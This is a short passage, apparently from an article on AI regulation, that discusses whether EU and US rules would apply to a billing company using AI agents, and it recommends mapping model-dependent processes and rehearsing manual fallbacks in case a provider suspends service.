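Most of these rules would not apply to the billing company. Correcting invoices and issuing refunds probably does not count as a high-risk use in the EU, and the company is far below the American bill's thresholds. It could still lose its agents if the government ordered their model's provider to suspend service. ITPro's experts advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model and to prepare a fallback for the most important ones. The billing company could also practise its fallback during its drills by having clerks issue the urgent refunds while the agents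 are stopped.
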